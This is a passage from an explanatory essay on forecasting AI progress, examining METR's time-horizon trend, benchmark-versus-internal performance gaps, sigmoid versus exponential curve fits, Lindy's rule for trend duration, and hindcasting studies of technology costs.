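Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption with item-response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to place students and questions on a single scale. It rates questions as difficult if able students get them wrong, and students as able if they get difficult questions right. Nguyen and Fithian treated 26 AIs as the students and METR's 228 tasks as the questions.

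METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data, assuming only that difficulty never falls as human time rises. METR's assumption held up well over most of the range, but difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both gains are tenfold and look identical on METR's chart.

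To check that the new curve wasn't just fitting noise, they estimated it on some families of tasks and used it to predict results on the others. It predicted more accurately than METR's kind of formula on all twelve measures they tried. Most of the gain in accuracy came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. So the correction makes some of the progress in the GPT-4 years look smaller, but it gives no reason to think that METR has exaggerated the progress since.

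Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. METR estimates each model's horizon without using its release date, so the method doesn't force the points onto a straight line. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising steadily with human time once tasks take weeks or months. If difficulty flattens again in that range, horizons could shoot up with little real improvement, and if it rises steeply, horizons could stall even as models keep getting better.

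They also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. In METR's formula, the chance of success is 50% when log₂ t = α/β. If β is the same for every model, each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount, β, to the model's ability α. A horizon that grows exponentially is therefore the same thing as an ability that rises by equal steps. People who say that AI is improving exponentially and people who say that it is improving steadily may agree about the data.

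Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of warming. We need such a unit to say that one model was a big leap and the next a small one. If Lewis is right, this undermines claims that AI progress in general is explosive or slowing. It is less of a problem for forecasts such as "a model will complete 40-hour software tasks half the time by the end of next year", because someone can check that result without equal units.

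Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, again with item-response theory, but doesn't tie the scale to human time or anything else outside the tests. Saturation is less of a problem, because a test that has become too easy can drop out while other tests that the same models took link old results to new ones. However, a score means little by itself, because ten points on the index don't correspond to anything as concrete as a task that takes an engineer five hours.

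### Tasks without an answer key

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can score, so a benchmark made of such tasks will tend to measure AI in the areas where it is improving fastest. Epoch AI looked for signs that progress had sped up and found them in three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no comparable acceleration. It tests models without external tools, which has not been a focus of recent training. However, it had only about a year of data from before the newer reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

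METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. In another, they had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are somewhat at odds, and the second is more informative about the trend. The models were still poor at the task, but they had improved within a year. Two grades are too few to estimate a growth rate, however, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these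 to remain hard to establish.

The Remote Labor Index also doesn't use automatic scoring. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). AI agents receive freelance projects that someone had paid for, and the index measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

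This is good evidence that the improvement extends well beyond problems a computer can mark. But a freelance project still comes with a brief and ends with something to hand over, unlike deciding what a company should research next. The index is also a poor basis for extrapolation. It rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, but a further two-and-a-half-fold rise would take it past 100%, the maximum, so it will have to level off soon even if AI keeps improving.

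### Benchmarks and real work inside AI companies

Naam, who objects to the time-horizon chart, calculates that the benchmark-based time horizon at 80% success is 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

The internal figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) and from Google's documentation for its model Gemini 4 Argon. The benchmark figures are estimates, not direct METR measurements. They convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the horizon METR would be expected to find. For the ratios of 33 and 41, Naam used the same model on both sides of each comparison.

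He also gives two larger ratios, 133 and 177, which compare the internal figures with an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. These are less useful, because they don't match the models and because 26.7 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusted its older set. But we can use them to calculate the internal horizons, which are about 12 minutes for OpenAI (26.7 hours divided by 133) and about 9 minutes for Google (26.7 hours divided by 177). If the ratios of 33 and 41 use the same internal figures, the benchmark horizons in the matched comparison were between six and seven hours.

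In September, OpenAI had announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim and the twelve-minute figure can both be true, low as the figure sounds, because the announcement is about what the system can do when the task is well defined, while the figure is about how reliably it does whatever employees ask.

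The time horizon depends heavily on the level of reliability required. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. That would put the internal 50% time horizon near two hours, which is about ten times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes but still far short of a working week. The wide gap between the two horizons also means that the chance of success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, so many short tasks must be failing for reasons other than their length. One such reason is the kind of work, since the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

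Naam lists three objections that critics have raised:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure to convert from.
- Anthropic may simply be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam has little data with which to test this, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures, and he criticises the company for it.
- Some of the tasks that employees set may be impossible.

Impossible tasks could greatly reduce a model's measured 80% time horizon. The model in the earlier example has even odds of success on 256-minute tasks and an 80% time horizon of 64 minutes. If 15% of the requests it receives are impossible for anyone, it has to succeed on about 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall, which means odds of 16 to 1. It has those odds only on tasks of 16 minutes or less, so its measured 80% time horizon falls to a quarter of what it was, although the model is just as capable.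 If more than 20% of requests were impossible, it would have no 80% time horizon. METR's tasks have much less of this problem because METR tries to remove confusing or broken ones.

A factor of four is far below 33, so this can't be the whole explanation unless the share of impossible tasks is close to 20%. The rest could well be a real difference between tidy tasks and ordinary work. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original ones. METR has also found that performance drops substantially when people grade the whole result instead of relying on a scoring program. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and a ratio of 33 is well within that range.

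The gap's effect on forecasts depends on whether it is growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work double every 3.6 months, as they do on the benchmark, real work lags the benchmark by about 18 months. Forecasts of real work based on the chart would then be too early by that amount, but the gap would give little reason to expect progress to stop. METR found similar exponential trends in several kinds of work with different horizons, which is some support for a constant lag.

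Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. A fixed share of impossible tasks can't explain the slower growth, since it would shorten the horizon without slowing its growth, but a change in what employees ask for might. OpenAI's September report found that agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. If people save the hardest jobs of any given length for the newest models, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than the models improve. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to tell whether the gap is widening or employees are assigning harder tasks. Until longer records exist, anyone who uses METR's chart to forecast the automation of research has to assume a growth rate for real work that nobody has measured well.

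## Can the data show whether growth will continue or level off?

METR sees no sign of slowing in its time-horizon data, but Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to METR's data and found an inflection point in June 2025. The data can support both readings because a sigmoid stays very close to an exponential for most of its rise, and the difference between the two curves is smaller than the error in measuring a time horizon.

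### How a logistic curve departs from an exponential

In exponential growth, a quantity A grows in proportion to its size: dA/dt = kA. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes, subtracting a small quadratic term turns this into logistic growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here K is the ceiling. When A is 1% of K, the subtracted term is 1% of kA, so the quantity grows 99% as fast as it would without a ceiling. When A reaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops.

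The solution is an exponential multiplied by a factor that starts near 1 and shrinks:

A(t) = K·e^(k(t − t₀)) × 1/(1 + e^(k(t − t₀)))

A logistic curve equals an exponential multiplied by 1/(1 + e^(k(t − t₀))), where t₀ is the inflection point. Suppose the curve initially doubles every four months, so that e^(k(t − t₀)) equals 2^((t − t₀)/4), with t in months. Seventeen months before the inflection point, this term is about 0.053. The multiplier is then 1/1.053, or about 0.95, so the logistic curve is about 5% below the exponential.

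| Months before inflection | Gap below the exponential | Current doubling time | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.5% | 4.1 months | 6.0 |
| 17 | 5% | 4.2 months | 4.3 |
| 11.5 | 12% | 4.5 months | 3.1 |
| 5 | 30% | 5.7 months | 1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 8 months | 1 |

The gap always equals the share of the ceiling that the curve has already reached, so spotting a plateau three doublings ahead requires detecting a shortfall of about 12%.

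This is harder with real data, because nobody knows the exponential that the curve started on. An analyst has to fit one to the same points, and a slightly longer doubling time will account for much of the shortfall. Changes in the doubling time also give little warning. In the example, it has lengthened by only half a month when three doublings remain, while METR's estimates of the doubling time for recent models range from 89 to 131 days, depending on the year the fitted line starts.

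The height of the ceiling is even harder to estimate than the date of the slowdown. METR warns that when only the left side of a logistic curve is available, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings). At a time horizon of five hours, a ceiling of 100 hours (tasks of two and a half working weeks) puts the curve 5% below the exponential, and a ceiling of 1,000 hours (half a working year) puts it 0.5% below. An analyst would need measurements accurate to a few per cent to tell which ceiling AI was approaching.

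### Measurement errors are larger than the gap

METR (2026) wrote in January that its error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction and were wider for the newest models. The two curves differ by a factor of two at the inflection point, so a single model's result can't separate them until about one doubling remains.

Averaging over several models helps only a little. If the errors were independent, detecting a gap of 12% would take about 30 models, all released around the same time, and detecting a gap of 5% would take about 180. METR's original trend line uses about 15 record-setting models spread over nearly seven years. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of METR's benchmark posted on the forum LessWrong, also argues that the trend is visible over several years but is hidden by noise over shorter periods.

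The errors aren't independent either, because every model attempts the same tasks. An error that shifts all the horizons equally does no harm here. The dangerous ones affect only the strongest models, since they bend the recent end of the line, which is also where a sigmoid would bend it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found several of these:

- Leaving out the tasks that are publicly available cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models moved by only 5% to 10%.
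- Other reasonable curves for the relation between task length and success lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%.
- The human times are noisy, and the tasks that look longest are probably overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, although the analysis couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

In the four-month example, the gap is 30% five months before the inflection point. An overestimate of that size in the newest horizons could hide a sigmoid that had almost reached its inflection point. Saturation of the test could instead make growth appear to level off when it hadn't.

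*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four growth curves to METR's task results, using models up to GPT-5.2. One was an exponential, two allowed growth to speed up, and one was a sigmoid with a ceiling on ability. All four fitted about equally well. The exponential reaches a one-month time horizon in September 2028 on average and the fastest curve reaches it in November 2027, while the sigmoid almost never reaches it. When METR's Thomas Kwa objected that data from older models would distinguish the curves, Moss added those models, and the four curves still fitted about equally well.

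The data are also little help in judging whether growth will accelerate. There is a good argument that it must. An AI that could do everything a person can would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so the curve would have to steepen at some point. But when Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, the data hardly changed the date he had assumed beforehand. METR notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing only the setting for how fast growth accelerates can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

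Assuming a logistic curve also makes the end of growth easier to detect in advance, because the curve slows down gradually. In the comments on *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential model*, another LessWrong post, one reader doubted that growth usually ends in a sigmoid and suggested that an exponential might instead stop abruptly. In that case, earlier data would show no departure from the exponential, just as examining emeralds now can't show whether they are green or grue.

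### The sigmoid with an inflection in June 2025

Ge and colleagues used the 15 models that had set records on METR's original tasks, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted this curve:

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is a model's 50% time horizon, d is its release date, and γ is the ceiling. The other two parameters set how steep the curve is and when it bends. The researchers chose the parameter values that minimized the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the curve and the measured horizons. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025 and a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. With horizons in minutes, the two curves typically miss by about 5 and 18 minutes, respectively.

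That looks like an easy win for the sigmoid, but METR never tried to minimise errors in minutes. It fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, and on that scale an error of a factor of two costs the same for every model. In minutes the costs are very unequal:

- GPT-4 has a horizon of about 4 minutes. A curve that puts it at 8 minutes has a squared error of 16.
- GPT-5 has a horizon of 137 minutes. A curve that puts it at 274 minutes has a squared error of 18,769.
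- GPT-2 has a horizon of at most a few seconds. A curve that puts it at zero has a squared error of less than 0.01, although on a logarithmic scale the error would be infinite.

The score therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. The sigmoid could be fitted to those with little regard for the first four years, whereas METR's line had to fit all the models at once. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two. A fair comparison would fit both curves to the values in minutes or both to their logarithms, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that theirs isn't fair.

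Fitting curves to the logarithm of the horizon is probably better for this data than fitting them to the horizon in minutes. METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, so a two-hour horizon could easily be wrong by an hour and a four-minute one by a few minutes. Fitting in minutes therefore gives the most weight to the points with the largest errors. If a curve typically misses by five minutes when the measurements that dominate its score could be off by an hour, it is partly fitting noise.

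The fit was also in-sample, meaning the researchers scored the curve on the same 15 models they had used to choose it. A good in-sample score shows that a curve can describe the past, but extra parameters almost always improve that score, whether or not they improve the forecast. Ge and colleagues list this as a limitation and say it was unavoidable with so few models.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested how well eight kinds of curve forecast METR's time horizons and three other measures. It fitted each curve to the early models, scored it on the models that came afterwards, then added one more observation and repeated the process. On three of the measures, including METR's, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for models trained to reason step by step and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. For METR's data, the lines were fitted to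 the logarithms of the horizons. None of the eight curves had a ceiling, so the test couldn't have shown that a plateau fitted best. One of them did allow the trend to bend once, in either direction, so the test could have shown a clear slowdown.

### What later models scored

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the fitted sigmoid's ceiling can be worked out from its inflection date. METR had measured OpenAI's o3, released that April, at 1 hour 32 minutes, and Grok 4, released in July, at 1 hour 50 minutes. The ceiling must have been roughly double these times, between about three and four hours.

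One model had already passed the sigmoid's fitted ceiling. METR published a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. This alone was weak evidence against the sigmoid, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6. Its time horizon, after a later correction, was just under 12 hours, and the lower end of its confidence interval was 5.3 hours. The working week that Faisal reported for GPT-6 Astra in November is roughly ten times the fitted ceiling.

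Some of the rise comes from METR's new tasks, which alone lifted GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion would put it at five or six hours, close to the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, so in February someone could still have defended the ceiling, though with difficulty. By November, horizons exceeded it by too much for the change of tasks to explain.

Critics of the preprint were right about the outcome, but they said so before most of the evidence had arrived. FAI wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models on the day the preprint appeared, "effectively debunking the paper in real time". But a release alone doesn't show how much a model has improved, and METR's figure for Opus 4.6 came later, with a very wide error bar.

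The miss rules out a plateau at a few hours and shows that a good in-sample fit is weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate, but it is not evidence against sigmoids in general. If the horizon is now 40 hours, a sigmoid with a ceiling of 400 hours would be only 10% below the exponential. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, its inflection point would be about eleven months away, and nobody could detect it in the present data. Each new record rules out sigmoids with ceilings below it, but those with much higher ceilings fit as well as before.

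METR's original trend, one doubling every seven months, also predicted too little growth, though it missed by less than the sigmoid did. If that trend had continued from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, the horizon in November 2026 would have been about ten hours. METR reported a horizon of a working week, which is about four times as long, although here too the new tasks may account for part of the difference.

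The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted a version of the paper for its 2026 meeting, titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The new title replaces the February version's question and its subtitle, "A Competing Hypothesis", with a flat denial. The abstract says that the inflection point has already passed and that the data do not support exponential growth even in the short term. It repeats that the paper aims to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast, and also calls for better ways of evaluating AI forecasts. That call is well founded, but the claim about the inflection point was much harder to defend by the end of 2026 than in February.

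### One exponential made of several sigmoids

The more interesting part of the paper is a second model, which treats progress as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here b is the ability of the base model, which comes mainly from training on large amounts of text, and r is the contribution of training it to reason step by step. For models without reasoning training, r is zero. Both follow sigmoids. The idea is that base models improved quickly until making them larger became too expensive, and that reasoning then became the main source of improvement. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, appeared in September 2024. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

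When quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add. Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about the product of several equally steep sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. At first every sigmoid is growing and the product grows exponentially. As each sigmoid levels off, it stops contributing to the growth, which ends when the last one has flattened. With three sigmoids and an initial doubling time of four months, the doubling time rises to about six months once the first has levelled off, and to about twelve once the second has. On a logarithmic chart, the product's curve gets less steep throughout.

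METR's line has bent upwards instead. A fixed set of technologies that all start together can't produce that bend, so new ones have to join later, as reasoning does in the second model. Suppose each new technology multiplies time horizons by eight over two years and then stops helping, and the next begins just as it stops. Horizons will double every eight months as long as this continues, even though each technology levels off. The line will go flat for a year if a technology arrives a year late, and steepen if two overlap.

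The airspeed record has a similar history. In Alexander's account, it rose through three or four generations of technology, from propellers to turbojets and finally ramjets, each of which improved until it reached its limits. The last generation reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and the record stopped there because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. An analyst who fitted a sigmoid to the propeller years could have correctly predicted the top speed of propeller planes and still badly underestimated how fast later aircraft would fly.

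The second model's fit statistics don't help in judging it. Its mean squared error was 204 with sigmoids and 2,875 with exponentials instead, which the researchers took as a sign that sigmoids were more plausible. But METR's plain exponential, with an error of 340, is the special case of the exponential version where reasoning contributes nothing, so the exponential version can't really fit worse. It scored worse because the researchers fitted it to AI models' success rates on individual tasks but measured its error on horizons in minutes. Epoch AI's forecast test is better evidence, and it supports treating reasoning models as a separate technology but not the plateau.

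The second model's forecast was also stronger than its fit could justify, though it held up longer than the simple sigmoid's. It stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, when a seven-month doubling time would have put the horizon at about seven hours, and then flattened. By then both of its sigmoids were at or past their inflection points, so each could at most double again, which puts the ceiling below about 28 hours. A working week is longer than that, but the difference is small enough that METR's newer tasks could account for it. Results from 2027 should be clearer.

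Ge and colleagues' critics tended to overlook that their main conclusion was conditional. They wrote that "if breakthroughs stop happening, then exponential progress will end". In their view, anyone who extends METR's line is predicting that further breakthroughs as large as reasoning will keep arriving in time. They thought only knowledge of the field could settle whether that will happen, which is close to Norton's view of induction.

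The same reasoning can produce forecasts that don't depend on choosing a curve. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the recent pace at about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the computing budget. This forecast names a cause, and AI companies could check it against their own spending. In November 2026 the pace was still about tenfold a year, so growth had not yet slowed.

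## How long do trends last?

Fitting curves to time horizons can't show when their growth will slow, so some forecasters ask more generally how long trends usually last. One method estimates this from the trend's current age alone. Another tests how well extending a trend line would have predicted earlier technologies.

### A formula that needs only the trend's age

In 1969 the American astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He told a friend that it had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later. Gott assumed only that the moment of his visit was not special, so he was equally likely to be seeing any part of the Wall's life, and he used no knowledge of German politics.

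The same assumption gives a formula for any trend. Call the trend's present age a and its total lifespan, which nobody knows yet, T.

1. If now is a random moment in the trend's life, the fraction of that life already past, a/T, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The chance that the fraction is at most x is therefore x.
2. The trend lasts at least another t years if T is at least a + t. This is the same as a/T being at most a/(a + t).
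3. So the chance that the trend lasts at least another t years is a/(a + t).

The formula gives the Wall a 75% chance of standing for at least another two and two-thirds years and a 25% chance of standing for at least another 24, so there is a 50% chance that it falls between those two times.

The chance is 50% when t equals a, so a trend's median remaining life equals its present age, which is Lindy's rule. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) traces the name to the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who took it from an anecdote set in Lindy's, a New York delicatessen, about predicting comedians' careers.

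The mean remaining life, by contrast, is infinite. It is the sum of the chances of survival over all future years, and the total up to year t is a · ln(1 + t/a), which grows without limit. A trend has a 10% chance of lasting another nine times its present age and a 1% chance of lasting another 99 times its age. These rare, very long lifespans dominate the mean but hardly affect the median. Ord therefore thinks the formula is safer for estimating a median than for anything that depends on the far future.

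### Applying the formula to AI

In May 2026 Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, offered Lindy's rule as the default for anyone who distrusts detailed models of AI progress. Counting from 2019, the trend was seven years old, so under the rule the chance that it would end within two years was 1 − 7/(7 + 2), or 22%.

Alexander also wrote that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years. Seven years should be the median, as he says elsewhere in the post, because the formula behind his 22% has no finite average. A rule with a mean of seven years would give different odds. Ord shows that if the mean remaining life always equals the present age, the chance of lasting another t years is the square of Gott's figure. The chance of the trend ending within two years would then be 40% rather than 22%, and the median remaining life would be just under three years.

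The choice of starting date makes at least as much difference:

| Trend counted from | Age in 2026 | Chance it ends within 2 years | Chance it lasts another 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 years | 12.5% | 58% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 41% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 17% |

Each of these dates is defensible. Deep learning had its breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, GPT-2 came out in 2019, and the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Alexander himself calls the choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary.

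The dates also belong to different trends. Alexander describes the rule as a forecast of when a trend "changes shape", based on the time since it last did so. METR's line became steeper around 2024, so if the trend is the present pace of improvement, it is about two years old and has an even chance of changing within two more, possibly by accelerating again. If the trend is that deep learning keeps getting better at all, it is fourteen years old and has a seven in eight chance of lasting another two. Someone could accept both figures and conclude that AI will probably keep improving, but that nobody should count on the current doubling time.

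### Why age could be evidence at all

Ord explains why a trend's age can be evidence about its future with a problem that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied two centuries ago. An urn holds black and white balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws n balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, and all of them are white. If every proportion was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2).

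If each draw is a year and a black ball means that the trend ends, then after seven unbroken years the chance of a break in the eighth is 1/9. The chance of a break within the next two years is 20%, close to Gott's 22%.

The contents of the urn never change in this example. Each white ball is evidence that there aren't many black ones, so the observer becomes more confident even though the trend has become no more likely to continue. Ord shows that the effect still occurs if the risk of ending rises with age, as long as the risk doesn't rise too fast and its initial size is unknown. The effect disappears if the risk grows exponentially, as it does for adult humans. It also fades with time if the risk can't fall below some fixed minimum, because a long run then can't be evidence that the risk is close to zero.

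### Objections to the rule

A common complaint is that the rule always fails at the end of a trend. Suppose a trend lasts 20 years and someone applies the rule every year. For the first ten years the forecasts are too short, and for the next ten they are too long. On the last day, the rule predicts that the trend will last another 20 years.

Ord replies that these errors balance. If we make the estimate at every moment of every trend's life, half the estimates are too high and half are too low, whatever the true pattern of lifespans. The rule is therefore well calibrated in one sense, but it can still be very inaccurate. For a woman who lives to 80, it predicts at age 10 that she will die at 20, and at age 70 that she will live to 140. Ord's reply supports the rule as a fair bet at a random moment. But because the rule, like Russell's chicken, is most optimistic just before the end, it can't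 warn anyone that a trend is about to stop.

Another objection is that people don't ask about a trend at a random moment. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, accepts this and says he wouldn't use the formula at a wedding, because the guests are there to see a marriage begin. Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, give the example of tourists bused in to see a geyser start erupting. They see the first few minutes however long the eruption lasts, so they can't use its age at that point to predict how long it will continue.

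Most people began asking how long AI progress would last only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If public attention usually comes early in a technology's rise, AI progress has longer left than the rule implies, but it may have less if attention comes only once growth has become spectacular and expensive. This objection makes the rule's figures less certain without showing whether they are too long or too short.

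Share prices are a plainer counterexample to the rule that trends usually last as long again. An investor can't expect to beat the market just by buying the hundred shares that rose most over the past three years and holding them for three more. Traders look for this kind of pattern, and if they expected a share to rise for three years, they would buy it now and push up the price at once. But predictable improvements in AI don't disappear this way, because expecting a better model next year doesn't make this year's model any better.

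In the most thorough criticism, *Predicting future duration from present age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2008) argues that the derivation works only for someone who doesn't yet know the age. If we pick a living dog at random, there is a 50% chance that it is in the first half of its life. Once we learn that it is 14, we should no longer think it has a 50% chance of reaching 28. We should estimate its lifespan from what we know about dogs, ruling out only lifespans shorter than 14 years.

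Caves tested Gott's confidence with a bet. In 1999 he listed 24 dogs owned by people in his university department, six of them more than ten years old. For each of the six, he offered Gott 2 to 1 odds on a $1,000 bet that the dog would not live to twice its current age. By Gott's formula, he could expect to win $3,000 in total from the six bets, but he refused, saying "I don't do bets". By 2008 all six dogs had died, and none had reached twice its 1999 age.

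Gott answered that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition, and that the formula should do well on all 24 dogs together. He had tested it on larger groups. Of the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day his original article appeared in 1993, 295 had left office within the formula's 95% confidence range, 17 had not, and one case was undecided.

Such successes are easier than they sound because the 95% range is so wide. It runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times the present age, or from about nine weeks to 273 years for a seven-year-old AI trend. Gott's reply also removes most of what made the formula interesting, because someone forecasting AI already knows roughly how old the trend is and wants to know about that trend, not a random member of a large group.

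Caves says the formula is right if, before learning a trend's age, we think a total lifespan of T years has a probability proportional to 1/T². The chance that the trend lasts longer than T is then proportional to 1/T. Given that it has already lasted a years, its chance of lasting t more is 1/(a + t) divided by 1/a, which is Gott's a/(a + t). The initial assumption has no built-in timescale. Caves concludes that the rule is the best bet for someone who can't identify a timescale, but that one is easy to identify for most human activities.

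Monton and Kierland defend the weaker claim that, for many things, a greater age makes a longer future more likely, although by a different amount than Gott's formula gives. A couple who have been married for years will probably stay together longer than one who married a few weeks ago. But Gott's formula would be absurd for newlyweds, since it gives a one-minute-old marriage an even chance of ending within the next minute.

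AI has some identifiable timescales. If the cost of the largest training run started at $1 billion and grew by a factor of 2.3 a year, in about fourteen years a single run would cost as much as the world's current annual output. Gott's formula gives a seven-year-old trend a 33% chance of lasting another fourteen years, which is far too high for this one. But the capacity that companies have already ordered makes a sudden end to the growth in computing power less likely than the formula implies. Together, these facts make an intermediate duration more likely.

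The philosopher Elliott Sober objected to the whole approach. He held that whether now is a random moment in a trend's life is a factual question, and that people without data should get some. Monton and Kierland find this unhelpful when data are hard to get, and point out that almost anyone would be more surprised to see a geyser stop after erupting for years than after erupting for a few minutes. Data on technological trends are available, however.

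### Testing extrapolation on real technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, gathered yearly costs for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, beer and solar power. They tested forecasts by hindcasting, which means fitting a curve to the data up to some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Epoch AI later used much the same method for measures of AI.

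They tried six formulas, and two of the simplest did well. Under the first, a general version of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. (Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years.) Under the second, Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law did slightly better, but production usually grows exponentially, which makes the two laws almost impossible to tell apart. A formula that combined them fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

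*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the errors of the two laws. When one predicts too much progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount, so a forecaster who gets the same answer from both has little extra reason to trust it.

The errors in Nagy and colleagues' tests grew steadily as the forecasts reached further ahead. Using data up to 2009, they predicted that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two in either direction. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with a typical error of a factor of about five.

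Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why errors grow like this. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. The forecaster takes the average change over the last m years and extends it for another τ years. This goes wrong for two reasons:

- **Shocks accumulate.** A bad year shifts the whole future path, and later years add shocks of their own. This part of the squared error grows in proportion to τ.
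- **The estimated rate is slightly wrong.** The forecaster repeats the same mistake for every year of the forecast. This part of the squared error grows in proportion to τ²/m.

The expected squared error is therefore proportional to τ + τ²/m. With five years of data, the typical error is five times as large for a ten-year forecast as for a one-year forecast, and nine times as large for a twenty-year forecast.

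The two parts are equal when τ = m, meaning the forecast looks as many years ahead as the record covers. Past that point, most of the error comes from having the wrong rate. The record of AI time horizons is about seven years long, so on this model the error in a forecast for 2028 would come mainly from chance variation over the next two years. By 2040, it would come mainly from mismeasuring the true rate. The model assumes a constant true rate, so it leaves out the possibility that the trend changes.

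Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with range as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model implied. The researchers attributed this to good and bad years tending to come in runs. Progress at long range was slightly slower than forecast, but up to 11 years ahead this bias was too small to distinguish from chance, and beyond that there were few technologies left to test. Some trends changed direction, but not often or sharply enough to make extrapolation useless.

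This is good evidence that extending a trend is a sensible way to forecast a technology. Extrapolation also compares well with the alternatives. For several decades, forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three, and in a 2022 tournament, simple extrapolation beat individual forecasters on AI.

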